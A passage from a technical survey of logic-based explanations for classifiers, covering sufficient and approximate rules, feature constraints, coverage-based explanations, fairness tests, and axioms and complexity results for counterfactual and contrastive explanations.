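- some rule with at most $n^{\varepsilon}$ literals has a precision of at least $1 - \varepsilon$;
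- every rule with a precision of at least $\varepsilon$ has at least $n - n^{\varepsilon}$ literals.

With $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and 10,000 features, this would mean confusing a case where a ten-literal rule is right three quarters of the time with one where even a precision of one quarter takes 9,990 literals. The construction starts with a tree for which it is hard to tell whether setting some features to 1 makes class 1 likely. It then adds many new features and also assigns class 1 to any instance with a 1 on all of them. For the instance with a 1 on every feature, a long rule listing the new features always works, but a short rule exists only if setting some features to 1 makes class 1 likely in the original tree.

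These theorems concern trees and circuits built to be difficult. Arenas and colleagues also found easy cases. One is finding a minimal rule for a monotone tree, in which changing a 0 to a 1 never takes an instance out of class 1. For an instance of class 1, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the precision, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. We can therefore discard the literals with value 0 and run the usual single pass on the rest. Both problems are also easy for trees in which no subtree shares more than a fixed number of features with the rest of the tree. For other trees, they report that solvers for logical formulas can handle problems of practical size.

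### Rules that are exact on a dataset

As Geng and colleagues describe them, Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules must match the explained instance, have no exceptions among the records in a dataset and be as short as possible. They are the shortest sample rules, so they satisfy Validity. However, Geng and colleagues found that 97.4% of such rules for Adult had exceptions elsewhere in the feature space. In the experiment with hidden six-condition rules, only 1.3% had no exceptions, a smaller share than for Anchors. Requiring the shortest rule makes exceptions elsewhere more likely, because it favours rules that omit every condition not needed to rule out exceptions in the dataset.

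Whether this is a defect depends on whether the rule describes past decisions or predicts new ones. A bank might tell Alice, "every applicant in our records with ten open accounts was declined". No invented applicant can refute that, and Alice can use it to check whether the bank treated her like earlier applicants. "Everyone with ten open accounts will be declined" is a prediction, and a few past cases are weak evidence for it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls explanations computed logically from a sample a "rigorous alternative" to those from tools such as Anchors. That rigor applies to the sample, while Anchors rules are meant to hold for unseen inputs.

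A dataset-exact rule also supports such a claim if enough records match it. Suppose the records are a random sample from the population and the explained instance has $n$ features, which gives $2^n$ possible rules for it. If a rule's true precision is below $1 - \varepsilon$, the chance that $k$ matching records include no exception is less than $e^{-\varepsilon k}$. The chance that any of the $2^n$ rules has such low precision but no exceptions among $k$ matching records is therefore at most $2^n e^{-\varepsilon k}$. For 12 features and a precision of 0.95, this bound falls below 5% once $k$ reaches 227. An exact rule matched by 227 records is thus very probably an anchor for that population, but one matched by only three records could have very low precision there.

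### Continuous features

Incomes and temperatures vary continuously, so a useful rule about them gives ranges instead of single values. A rule with a range for each of several features describes a box in the feature space. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) uses topology, the mathematics of nearness and boundaries, to characterise which classifiers such rules can explain.

Suppose every range in a rule has some width and excludes its endpoints. An instance then has a sufficient rule exactly when some box around it lies entirely within its class, which means the instance isn't on the boundary of that class. If the features can take any real values and there are at least two classes, some instances always lie on the boundary of their own class. These instances have no sufficient rule, so no explainer that uses only sufficient rules satisfies Success.

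For a lender that requires an income of at least 50,000, the only problem is the applicant who earns exactly 50,000. Letting ranges include an endpoint solves this, because "income at least 50,000" is then a rule. It also works for every decision tree that compares features with thresholds, because each leaf is a box that includes some of its edges.

For other classifiers, no choice of endpoints gives a sufficient rule wider than a single point. Suppose a classifier puts the rational numbers in one class and the irrational numbers in another. Every range wider than a point contains both. But a number picked at random from such a range is irrational with probability 1, so the range is a perfectly precise rule for the irrational class.

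Lebesgue's density theorem extends this to any classifier whose classes have a well-defined volume, provided instances are uniformly distributed over a bounded feature space. For any precision threshold below 1, a randomly chosen instance then has, with probability 1, a box around it that meets the threshold. Approximate rules therefore exist almost everywhere, even where sufficient rules don't. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the box, and a very small one would explain little more than the instance itself.

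### The case for allowing exceptions

Exact rules can be far longer than the pattern they describe. Suppose a committee of 101 people decides by majority and all of them vote yes. A sufficient rule has to list 51 yes votes. If the other votes are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, a rule listing only 16 yes votes has a precision of about 0.96. The other 35 votes in the exact rule only exclude the rare cases in which at least 51 of the remaining 85 members vote no.

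The excluded inputs often can't occur. A sufficient rule for the antelope must hold even for feathered animals that give milk, which requires extra conditions that are uninformative about real animals. *Hard to Explain* (2024) redefines explanations by counting so that they ignore inputs outside the intended context. Ignatiev accepts that the verdicts on Anchors assume explanations should hold over the entire feature space, and notes that exact methods can work with a restricted space. Somebody must then describe which inputs are possible, whereas Anchors gets a rough description from the data.

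Anchors can also explain models that exact methods can't handle. Ribeiro and colleagues used Anchors on a translation system and an image classifier, while Narodytska and colleagues needed networks with about 25 neurons per layer for their exact method. The advantage is smaller for models such as boosted trees, for which Ignatiev and colleagues checked a rule in 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average and repaired it in 0.12 to 8.26 seconds.

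For a typical matching input, then, a rule with a precision of 0.95 is often more useful than an exact one. The strongest objection is that the person asking for an explanation isn't a random input. With a threshold of 0.85, Susan's explanation is {E = 1}, which doesn't mention her grades, although she would have been denied with low ones. A sufficient rule always contains every feature that could change the decision on its own, but an approximate rule can leave one out. If the missing feature were age or sex, the explanation would hide discrimination despite its high average precision. The people for whom the rule is wrong may also all belong to one small group.

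Exact reasoning can fix this without lengthening the rule. The solver that Ignatiev and colleagues used can list a rule's exceptions as well as detect them. The rule {E = 1} has only one kind of exception, so the college could tell Susan that it admits everyone who passes the exam, except first-time applicants with low grades and no work experience. This explanation is exact, and it shows her that her grades mattered.

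## Features that depend on one another

Many combinations of feature values never occur. Everyone over 65 is also over 18, and nobody is both male and pregnant. The usual definition of a minimal sufficient rule treats every combination as possible, so a rule has to guarantee the class even for people who can't exist. Rules can instead be checked only against people who could exist, but Cooper and Amgoud show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that this can create thousands of redundant rules. They remove these by comparing which possible instances each rule matches.

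### A rule about voters

Suppose $f_1 = 1$ means that a person is over 65, and $f_2 = 1$ means that the person is over 18. A classifier assigns class 1, "may vote", exactly when $f_2 = 1$.

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a child of 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | an adult of 40 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | an adult of 70 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | nobody | 0 |

If we count the impossible fourth row, the 70-year-old has one minimal sufficient rule, {f2 = 1}. The rule {f1 = 1} isn't sufficient, because the fourth row matches it and has class 0. Without that row, {f1 = 1} becomes sufficient, since everyone over 65 is over 18. It is also minimal, because the empty rule would match the child. "You may vote because you are over 65" is then a valid explanation, although it wrongly suggests that the 40-year-old may not vote.

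Counting the impossible row gives the better answer here, but only by luck. The program could have tested for "f1 = 1 or f2 = 1" instead, which gives every possible person the same class as before but puts the impossible row in class 1. Now {f1 = 1} is sufficient even with all four rows. The child's only minimal sufficient rule becomes {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}, although anyone who isn't over 18 can't be over 65. The explanations have changed only because the impossible row has a different class.

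Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, therefore require that explanations not depend on the classes of impossible instances. They give all impossible instances the class they want to explain, then compute ordinary minimal sufficient rules with existing software. To explain the 70-year-old, they would give the fourth row class 1, and to explain the child, class 0. The results are exactly the minimal rules that are sufficient among possible instances. Each minimal sufficient rule for the whole feature space contains at least one of these rules, so the shortest explanation never gets longer. Giving impossible instances the opposite class can lengthen the shortest explanation but never shorten it, because every rule then has to exclude all impossible instances.

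### How redundant rules multiply

For example, an exam might have 20 questions and a pass mark of 10. Twenty features record which answers were correct, and a 21st records whether the candidate passed. A classifier awards a certificate exactly when the 21st feature is 1.

Over the whole feature space, a candidate with 20 correct answers has one minimal sufficient rule, {pass = 1}. If we exclude impossible records, any ten correct answers also guarantee a pass and hence a certificate, while nine don't. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten answers out of 20, so the candidate now has 184,757 minimal rules. (Cooper and Amgoud use this kind of example, without the exam, and give a formula that yields 352,716 because it counts choices from all 21 features.) The same rules also appear without the constraint if the program awards a certificate for "pass = 1 or at least ten correct answers".

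### Coverage and three kinds of explanation

Let $P$ be the set of possible instances. The coverage of a rule $R$ is the set of possible instances that match it:

$$\text{cov}(R) = \{x \in P : R \subseteq x\}.$$

One rule is wider than another if it covers everything the other covers and more. The rule {f2 = 1} is wider than {f1 = 1}, since it covers the 40-year-old as well as the 70-year-old. Anchors measures coverage as a probability, so it can rank any two rules. Here coverage is a set, so often neither of two rules is wider than the other.

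Cooper and Amgoud define three kinds of explanation for an instance $x$:

- A **coverage-based** rule matches $x$ and guarantees its class among possible instances, and no other rule that does both is wider.
- A **minimal coverage-based** rule is a coverage-based rule that contains no smaller coverage-based rule.
- **Preferred** rules are a selection of minimal coverage-based rules, with one rule for each different coverage.

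The 70-year-old has a single coverage-based rule, {f2 = 1}. The child has two, {f2 = 0} and {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}, because both cover only people who aren't over 18. Only the first is minimal. The third definition makes a difference if the form also has a feature "minor", which is 1 exactly when f2 = 0. Then {f2 = 1} and {minor = 0} are both minimal coverage-based rules for the 70-year-old, and a preferred explainer returns one of them. For the exam candidate, each of the three definitions leaves only {pass = 1} out of the 184,757 rules.

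### Shortest, irreducible and widest

If there are no constraints, removing a literal from a rule always widens it, and one sufficient rule for an instance can be wider than another only if it has a subset of its literals. Having no removable literal and having the widest coverage are then the same requirement. Having the fewest literals is stricter, since minimal rules can differ in length. With constraints, all three requirements differ:

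| Rule | No removable literal | Fewest literals | Widest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| {f1 = 1} for the 70-year-old | yes | yes | no |
| {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} for the child | no | no | yes |
| The four-literal rule for a head-injury patient (below) | yes | no | yes |

The patient comes from experiments in which Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on 6,945 cases of head injury to predict whether the outcome would be favourable. They replaced each feature that has several categories with one yes/no feature per category, of which exactly one is 1. This is called one-hot encoding, and it makes most combinations of the new features impossible. The patient had two essentially different minimal rules among possible instances:

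- first age group, motor category 5, pupil category 1;
- not in the sixth age group, not in the seventh, motor category 5, pupil category 1.

The second rule is longer but covers more people, because everyone in the first age group is outside the sixth and seventh. Gorji and Rubin return both rules, since they see no neutral way to choose between brevity and generality. They decided against requiring the widest coverage because it can eliminate shorter reasons. Cooper and Amgoud's definitions exclude the first rule.

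The wider rule seems the better explanation because it shows that the prediction would be the same in any of the first five age groups, while the shorter rule suggests that the patient had to be in the first. Similarly, "over 65" is a bad explanation of why someone is allowed to vote, because it is a much narrower condition than the one that matters.

But wide rules can also be uninformative. A candidate who asks why they got a certificate may learn little from "you passed". Whenever one feature summarises the others, coverage favours that feature, even if the program never uses it. For example, if the program counted the correct answers itself instead of reading the pass feature, its outputs on possible candidates would be the same, so {pass = 1} would still be the only coverage-based rule.

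Requiring the widest coverage doesn't remove every strange rule either. In another experiment, Gorji and Rubin explained why a decision tree classified a noughts-and-crosses board as a win for X, who had filled the top row. The number of minimal rules rose from eight without constraints to 11 when no square could hold both symbols, and to 46 when the players also had to alternate. One of the 46 mentions only three empty squares and an O in a corner. Gorji and Rubin defend it by arguing that X must have won, because O can't have completed a line and the board isn't full. The rule "X fills the top row" isn't wider, because the strange rule also covers boards on which X won in the left column.

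### Seven axioms

Cooper and Amgoud compare the explainers by seven axioms. Four are the familiar Success, Explainability, Irreducibility and Coherence, now restricted to possible instances. Two rules for different classes therefore satisfy Coherence if no possible instance matches both, even if the rules don't assign different values to the same feature. For example, {milk = 1} for the antelope and {feathers = 1} for the crow no longer violate Coherence if we add the constraint that no animal has both milk and feathers.

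The other three axioms are new. Conformity, which has another name in the paper, requires that explanations violate no constraint. Independence forbids giving an instance two explanations if one is wider than the other. Non-Equivalence forbids giving an instance two explanations with the same coverage.

All the explainers below satisfy Success, Explainability and Conformity, so the table shows only the other four axioms.

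| Explainer returns | Irreducibility | Coherence | Independence | Non-Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sufficient rules, impossible instances counted | no | yes | no | no |
| Minimal sufficient rules, impossible instances counted | no | yes | no | no |
| Minimal rules sufficient among possible instances | yes | yes | no | no |
| Coverage-based rules | no | yes | yes | no |
| Minimal coverage-based rules | yes | yes | yes | no |
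| Preferred rules | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All sample rules | no | no | no | no |
| Minimal sample rules | yes | no | no | no |
| Coverage-based rules from a sample | no | no | no | no |
| Minimal coverage-based rules from a sample | yes | no | no | no |
| Preferred rules from a sample | yes | no | yes | yes |

Three entries in the first two rows differ from the published table, which has "yes" for Non-Equivalence in both rows and for Irreducibility in the second. The published answers are right over the whole feature space, but the axioms as stated cover only possible instances. With the program that tests "f1 = 1 or f2 = 1", the child's minimal sufficient rule is {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}. Irreducibility fails because, without f1 = 0, the rule still covers no possible person of the other class. Non-Equivalence fails when two features always have the same value and the program assigns class 1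 if either is 1, because each feature then gives a rule with the same coverage.

Preferred rules satisfy all seven axioms, so the axioms are compatible. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for samples, because finding preferred rules requires searching all possible instances.

### The cost of finding the widest rule

To confirm that a rule is sufficient among possible instances, a solver has to show that no possible instance of another class matches it. To confirm that the rule is coverage-based, the solver also has to show that *for every* wider rule *there is* a matching possible instance of another class. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a rule is coverage-based is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, even if the classifier is known and quick to evaluate. This is one level above the problems that an ordinary solver for logical formulas handles. Testing for minimal coverage-based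 or preferred rules is equally hard.

Their algorithm starts with the whole instance as its rule and repeatedly replaces the current rule with a wider sufficient one until none exists. This takes at most $n$ rounds for $n$ features, because each new rule, together with the constraints, implies only some of the instance's literals that the previous rule implied. To make the result minimal, the algorithm then drops each literal whose removal leaves the coverage unchanged, which takes at most $2n$ ordinary solver calls.

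The search is much easier on a sample, where coverage means the set of sampled instances that match a rule. For each sampled instance that the current rule doesn't match, the algorithm only has to test one candidate for a wider rule. With $m$ sampled instances, testing a rule takes on the order of $m^2n$ steps and finding one takes $m^2n^2$, about $m$ times as long as for an ordinary minimal sample rule.

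Choosing the widest sample rule tends to favour rules with more evidence, but it can also replace a true rule with a false one. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the class is 1 if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1 or if $f_3$ and $f_4$ are both 1. No sampled instance has $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$, so $\{f_1 = 1\}$ and $\{f_1 = 1, f_2 = 1\}$ cover the same sampled instances. Minimality then selects $\{f_1 = 1\}$, which is false of the classifier. Similarly, if a sample contains the child and the 70-year-old but nobody aged between 18 and 65, "over 65" and "over 18" have the same coverage, and the preferred explainer may return either.

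### Constraints and discrimination

Darwiche and Hirth's test for bias, which changes only protected features such as sex, can fail when features depend on one another. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, describe an employer in a country where only women may take three months of parental leave. Suppose the employer denies a bonus to all women and gives it to all men. For a woman who took the leave, changing only her sex would produce a man who took it, which is impossible, so the test has nobody to compare her with. "Took three months of leave" is also a minimal rule when only possible people are considered, and it doesn't mention sex. Requiring the widest coverage rules out this explanation, because "is a woman" covers more people.

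Cooper and Bousdira therefore call a decision fair if at least one of its minimal coverage-based rules contains no protected feature. Their definition can also reveal discrimination that ignoring constraints would hide. For example, an adoption agency records whether the child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. It approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other. For a family of one race, the only minimal sufficient rule over the whole feature space is that both parents match the child, which Cooper and Bousdira regard as a legitimate reason. But if any two of the three matches hold, so does the third. Among possible families, the agency therefore approves a couple exactly when the parents are the same race, and the only coverage-based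 rule for this family is "the parents have the same race".

Sometimes a protected feature appears in the explanation even though the classifier's formula doesn't mention it. In another of their examples, a company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. Women who give birth must take both kinds of leave, and part-time men can't take both. When the company refuses a part-time woman who took both, the only minimal coverage-based rule that explains the refusal is "female and part-time". This seems right, since the company refuses every part-time woman but allows part-time men who took either kind of leave to work from home.

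A simpler test checks that possible people who differ only in protected features always get the same class. It needs one solver call, but it misses the work-from-home case. Cooper and Bousdira prove that the two tests agree for a classifier as a whole if no constraint links protected features to the others. Otherwise, their test may be much harder to run. The best upper bound they give for testing a single decision is the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, while an ordinary solver handles problems at the first level.

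### Where constraints come from

The safest constraints come from how features are encoded, for example from one-hot encoding or from two thresholds on the same number, such as 18 and 65. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) notes that the conditions in a tree learned from numerical or categorical data usually depend on one another. According to the *Theories* page of its documentation, the software library PyXAI can derive such constraints itself, and the other source is experts.

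Experts can get constraints wrong. If we leave out a true constraint, every rule we find is still sufficient for real instances, though it may be longer than necessary. Adding a false one means we stop checking some instances that do occur, and a rule can have exceptions among them. Cooper and Amgoud mention the platypus, which gives milk and lays eggs. Somebody who had never heard of it might add the constraint that no animal does both, and "lays eggs" could then pass as a sufficient reason for not being a mammal. Leaving out a doubtful constraint is therefore safer when explaining a decision, but not when testing for discrimination, as the adoption agency shows.

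Constraints can also come from data. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat each feature in turn as the class and look for short if-then rules with no exceptions in the training data. From six records of the Adult dataset, they get "every husband is married". The minimal sufficient rule for one husband lists his education, marital status, occupation and family relationship, and this constraint makes his marital status unnecessary. They also report that Anchors, LIME and SHAP can score significantly better on correctness when impossible inputs no longer count as exceptions.

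These learned constraints are only sample rules, so a single new record can refute them. For example, the same six records contain no exception to "everybody with a master's degree is a woman". A larger dataset would include exceptions to this rule, but it could still lack other rare combinations. Yu and colleagues assume that the data can be trusted, and their method reports which constraints each explanation relied on. A person can then accept an explanation that relies on husbands being married and reject one that relies on a coincidence in the data.

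## Axioms for counterfactual explanations

A sufficient rule can explain why a bank turned applicants down, but many would rather know what would have got them the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. If Alice earns $20,000 and a bank refuses her a loan, the bank might tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of $35,000. Amgoud and Cooper apply the axiomatic method to such explanations.

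In their main example, a classifier suggests where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

A counterfactual explanation can contain values that the instance has now, or values that it could have instead. For example, if a classifier suggests the beach on a hot day, {hot} means "if it had not been hot, the suggestion would have been different", and {mild} means "if it had been mild, the suggestion would have been different".

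### The nine axioms

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of explanations for instance $x$, and let $x[R]$ be the instance we get by giving $x$ the values in $R$. Each condition applies to every explanation $R$ in $\Phi(x)$ and every instance $y$.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every instance gets an explanation | $\Phi(x) \neq \emptyset$ |
| Explainability | No explanation is empty | $R \neq \emptyset$ |
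| Equivalence | Instances of the same class get the same explanations | $\kappa(x) = \kappa(y) \Rightarrow \Phi(x) = \Phi(y)$ |
| Feasibility | The instance matches its explanations | $R \subseteq x$ |
| Coreness | Explanations contain only literals shared by the whole class | $\kappa(y) = \kappa(x) \Rightarrow R \subseteq y$ |
| Sceptical Validity | If $x$ loses exactly the literals in $R$, its class changes, whatever the new values | $x \setminus y = R \Rightarrow \kappa(y) \neq \kappa(x)$ |
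| Novelty | Explanations contain only values that $x$ does not have | $R \cap x = \emptyset$ |
| Strong Validity | No instance that matches the explanation has the class of $x$ | $R \subseteq y \Rightarrow \kappa(y) \neq \kappa(x)$ |
| Weak Validity | Giving $x$ the values in the explanation changes its class | $\kappa(x[R]) \neq \kappa(x)$ |

Success, Explainability and Coreness come from the 2022 list, although Amgoud and Cooper rename Explainability "Non-Triviality".

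Weak and Strong Validity differ when, on a freezing day, the classifier suggests the cinema to a friend who likes reading. The explanation {skiing} satisfies Weak Validity because the classifier would suggest the mountain that day if the friend liked skiing. It violates Strong Validity because on a mild day the classifier suggests the cinema even to a friend who likes skiing.

Some of the axioms imply others:

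- Coreness implies Feasibility, since $x$ belongs to its own class and so contains all the core literals.
- Strong Validity implies Weak Validity, since $x[R]$ is one of the instances that match $R$.
- Weak Validity and Sceptical Validity each imply Explainability, since an empty explanation changes nothing.
- Coreness and Explainability together imply Sceptical Validity, since an instance without a core literal can't be in the class.
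- Novelty and Explainability together imply Sceptical Validity, but only because $x$ can't lose literals it doesn't have. The axiom therefore asks nothing of an explanation made of new values.

Their list omits one implication, that Weak Validity implies Sceptical Validity. If the values in $R$ change the class of $x$, at least one of them differs from $x$'s value for that feature, so again no instance meets the condition in Sceptical Validity. Sceptical Validity restricts only explanations that $x$ matches.

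### Seven conflicts

An explainer that never returns anything satisfies every axiom except Success, so all the conflicts involve Success. It is incompatible with each of these combinations:

1. Explainability and Coreness
2. Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
3. Novelty and Strong Validity
4. Explainability, Feasibility and Novelty
5. Feasibility and Weak Validity
6. Explainability, Equivalence and Feasibility
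7. Explainability, Equivalence and Novelty

The conflict with Feasibility and Weak Validity has the shortest proof. By Success, $x$ has an explanation $R$, and by Feasibility, $x$ already has all the values in $R$. Giving $x$ those values changes nothing, so $x[R] = x$ and the class stays the same, which violates Weak Validity. This argument works for every instance of every classifier, so restricting the explainer to one family of classifiers doesn't remove the conflict.

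The conflict with Feasibility and Sceptical Validity needs a particular instance, and the freezing day with a friend who likes reading will do. Feasibility allows four explanations, and each violates Sceptical Validity:

- The empty set changes nothing.
- {freezing} fails because on a mild day the same friend still goes to the cinema.
- {reading} fails because on a freezing day a friend who likes climbing also goes to the cinema.
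- {freezing, reading} fails because a mild day and a friend who likes skiing lead to the cinema as well.

The explainer has nothing to return, so it violates Success. This proof relies on features with at least three values. If every feature has only two values, we can take any instance $y$ of another class and return the literals of $x$ that $y$ lacks. Only $y$ differs from $x$ on exactly those features, so Feasibility and Sceptical Validity hold. Every applicant to the college therefore has such an explanation.

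Combinations 1, 4 and 5 each imply Feasibility and Sceptical Validity, so those conflicts follow from the one just proved. They are still worth listing because they remain when all features have two values.

A classifier with two yes/no features shows the conflict with Novelty and Strong Validity. It gives class 0 when the features are equal and class 1 when they differ. An explanation of (0,0) made only of new values is part of (1,1), which has the same class. These two instances also show the conflicts that involve Equivalence. Equivalence would require them to have a common explanation, but they share no literal, which rules out Feasibility, and together they contain every literal, which rules out Novelty.

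Amgoud and Cooper prove that there are no other conflicts, apart from combinations that contain one of the seven or imply one.

### Five types of counterfactual

Different combinations of axioms lead to five types of explanation. An explainer satisfies the axioms in the second column if and only if everything it returns is of the corresponding type in the first column.

| Type | Axioms | Meaning for instance $x$ |
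|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Explainability | Every instance of the class has these values |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | If all these values of $x$ were different and the rest stayed the same, its class would change |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | No instance with these values has the class of $x$ |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | No instance with these values has the class of $x$, and all the values are new to $x$ |
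| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | If $x$ had these new values and stayed otherwise the same, its class would change |

These theorems allow an explainer to return only some of the reasons of a given type, which avoids the mistake in the 2022 uniqueness theorem. "Sufficient" here means sufficient to avoid the current class. With only two classes, a global sufficient reason is a sufficient rule for the other class, but with three, {mild} rules out the beach and leaves both the mountain and the cinema possible.

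The classifier gives these explanations for three of its nine instances:

| Type | Hot, climbing (beach) | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | {hot} | none | none |
| Local necessary | {hot}; {hot, climbing} | {mild}; {climbing} | none |
| Global sufficient | {mild}; {freezing}; 6 whole instances | {hot}; {reading}; 7 whole instances | {hot}; 5 whole instances |
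| Sceptical sufficient | {mild}; {freezing}; 4 whole instances | {hot}; {reading}; 3 whole instances | {hot}; 3 whole instances |
| Credulous sufficient | {mild}; {freezing}; 4 whole instances | {hot}; {freezing}; {reading}; {skiing}; 3 whole instances | {hot}; {skiing}; 3 whole instances |

Only the beach has a core literal, so only the beach has a global necessary reason. The mild day with a friend who likes climbing still has local necessary reasons. {mild} is one, because the same friend would go to the beach on a hot day and to the cinema on a freezing one, and {climbing} is another. {mild, climbing} is not a local necessary reason, because changing both values can give a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing, which also leads to the mountain.

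A global sufficient reason can include values that the instance $x$ already has. For example, "mild and reading" rules out the mountain, but on a mild day only "reading" would be a change. Removing all such values from a global sufficient reason always leaves a credulous one.

Every instance has global and credulous sufficient reasons, but reasons of the other three types may not exist. Amgoud and Cooper still conclude that necessary reasons, where they exist, seem to suit people better, because they are fewer and shorter. They base this on general findings that people like concise explanations and did not test the five types on anyone. Their example also exaggerates the difference. They compare one global necessary reason for the beach with eight global sufficient ones, but six of the eight are whole instances, and removing the superfluous ones leaves only {mild} and {freezing}. None of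 the nine axioms requires brevity, but an explainer could return only the minimal reasons of any type and still satisfy the axioms for that type.

Necessary reasons also work badly for numeric features. "Income = $20,000" would be a local necessary reason for refusing Alice only if the bank would have lent to her at every other income, including $19,000. She can instead use a sufficient reason for approval, such as an income of $35,000.

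### Where existing explainers fall

Almost all existing counterfactual explainers return credulous sufficient reasons. They look for the closest instance with another class and differ in how they measure closeness. Some minimise the set of changed features, some the number of changed features, and others a numerical distance. Amgoud and Cooper show that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all possible explanations, puts every credulous reason above everything else, and returns the top of the ranking. This allows an explainer to return any non-empty selection of credulous reasons, because we can rank the selected ones first.

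Their definition of a distance-based explainer also admits {mild, climbing} as an explanation for the hot day with a friend who likes climbing, since it leads to the same instance as {mild}. This violates Novelty, so the definition should require every value to be new. They also mistakenly omit some explanations that change a minimal set of features: {freezing} and {skiing} for the mild day with climbing, and {skiing} for the freezing day with reading.

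Other properties from the literature help to choose among credulous reasons. For instance, a reason may have to be plausible or involve only features that a person can change. Success can fail under such requirements, for example when only a different age would have changed the decision.

Most of the 2022 explainers for necessary reasons are of the global necessary type. Amgoud and Cooper include in this type the explainer that returns all the core literals of a class as a single reason. It doesn't quite fit, because it returns the empty explanation for Deny, which the definition of a global necessary reason excludes.

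### The cost of checking and finding

Amgoud and Cooper measure the difficulty of each type for classifiers given as Boolean formulas. The table covers yes/no features.

| Type | Checking a given reason | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Local necessary | linear time | NP-hard |
| Global sufficient | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Sceptical sufficient | co-NP-complete | linear time |
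| Credulous sufficient | linear time | NP-hard |

Checking a credulous reason takes one run of the classifier, on $x[R]$. Global and sceptical sufficient reasons are harder to check because they are claims about every instance that matches them. When each feature has two values, finding a sceptical reason is easy because any set of new values is part of the instance with every feature flipped. If that instance has another class, it is a sceptical reason, and otherwise none exists. With more than two values per feature, finding a sceptical reason becomes NP-hard and checking a local necessary reason becomes co-NP-complete.

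Finding a credulous reason is NP-hard because some formulas give almost every instance the same class, which makes any exception hard to find. The problem is easy if the training data contain an instance of another class, since the values in which it differs from $x$ are already a credulous reason.

Keeping the change small is harder. Amgoud and Cooper state that checking whether a reason changes a minimal set of features takes linear time, but the test in their proof determines only whether the class changes, not whether a smaller change would be enough. Their construction for the fewest-features explainer shows that the check is co-NP-complete. It turns any formula into a classifier and an instance for which changing every feature is minimal exactly when the formula has no solution other than all 1s.

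### How contrastive explanations determine sufficient rules

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can change the class. It lists the features but not their new values. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the contrastive explanations of an instance determine its minimal sufficient rules, and vice versa.

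Hitting sets connect minimal sufficient rules to contrastive explanations. A set hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one element with each of them, and it is a minimal hitting set if removing any element would make it miss one. If we treat a rule as the set of features it mentions, the minimal sufficient rules are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

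To see why, note that a rule $R$ that $x$ matches is not sufficient exactly when changing some features outside $R$ can change the class, which means some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside $R$. So $R$ is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation. Conversely, changing the features in a set $C$ can change the class exactly when the other literals of $x$ are not a sufficient rule. This means no minimal sufficient rule lies entirely outside $C$, so $C$ hits them all. Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result from Reiter's 1980s theorem about diagnosing faulty systems.

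Their example is a decision tree that predicts whether somebody will read a text. The answer is yes if the text is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. Take a short text by a known author that starts a new thread. Two minimal changes would lead to "skip":

- changing the length;
- changing both the thread and the author.

The minimal hitting sets of {length} and {thread, author} are {length, thread} and {length, author}. The minimal sufficient rules are therefore {short, new thread} and {short, known author}. Ignatiev and colleagues call {short, new thread} the only one, but their own theorem shows that this is a mistake. If it were the only rule, changing the thread alone would change the prediction, but the person would still read a short follow-up by a known author.

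A feature appears in some minimal sufficient rule if and only if it appears in some contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* states. A complete list of minimal sufficient rules and a complete list of contrastive explanations therefore contain the same features, so neither list should be judged better for the features it reveals. The features that form a contrastive explanation on their own are the necessary features, which a few queries can find.

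The lists can still differ greatly in length. Suppose a system has 20 pairs of switches and works if at least one switch in each pair is on. When all 40 are on, there are 20 contrastive explanations, each of which turns off both switches in one pair. There are more than a million minimal sufficient rules, since each picks one switch from every pair. If an explainer returns only one explanation, a contrastive one identifies two switches that could together stop the system, while a sufficient rule identifies 20 that keep it running.

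They also differ in how hard they are to compute. Finding a shortest sufficient rule is hard even for a decision tree, but finding a smallest contrastive explanation for a tree takes polynomial time, according to a 2020 result that Bassan and colleagues cite. To find the contrastive explanation, we can go through the leaves of other classes and count how many features of the instance would have to change to reach each one. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing all the contrastive explanations and then their smallest hitting set is often a faster way to find a shortest sufficient rule.

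The duality covers which features to change, but not their new values. On the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the contrastive explanations are {temperature} and {activity}. They don't show that a hot day would change the suggestion and a mild one wouldn't. Amgoud and Cooper object that when features have more than two values, such explanations guarantee only that some change exists, and are "of no use to a human user". This is too harsh, since a solver that finds a contrastive explanation also finds new values that work. But because the duality leaves out those values, axioms about sufficient rules can't replace axioms about counterfactuals.

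### Changes that come with a guarantee

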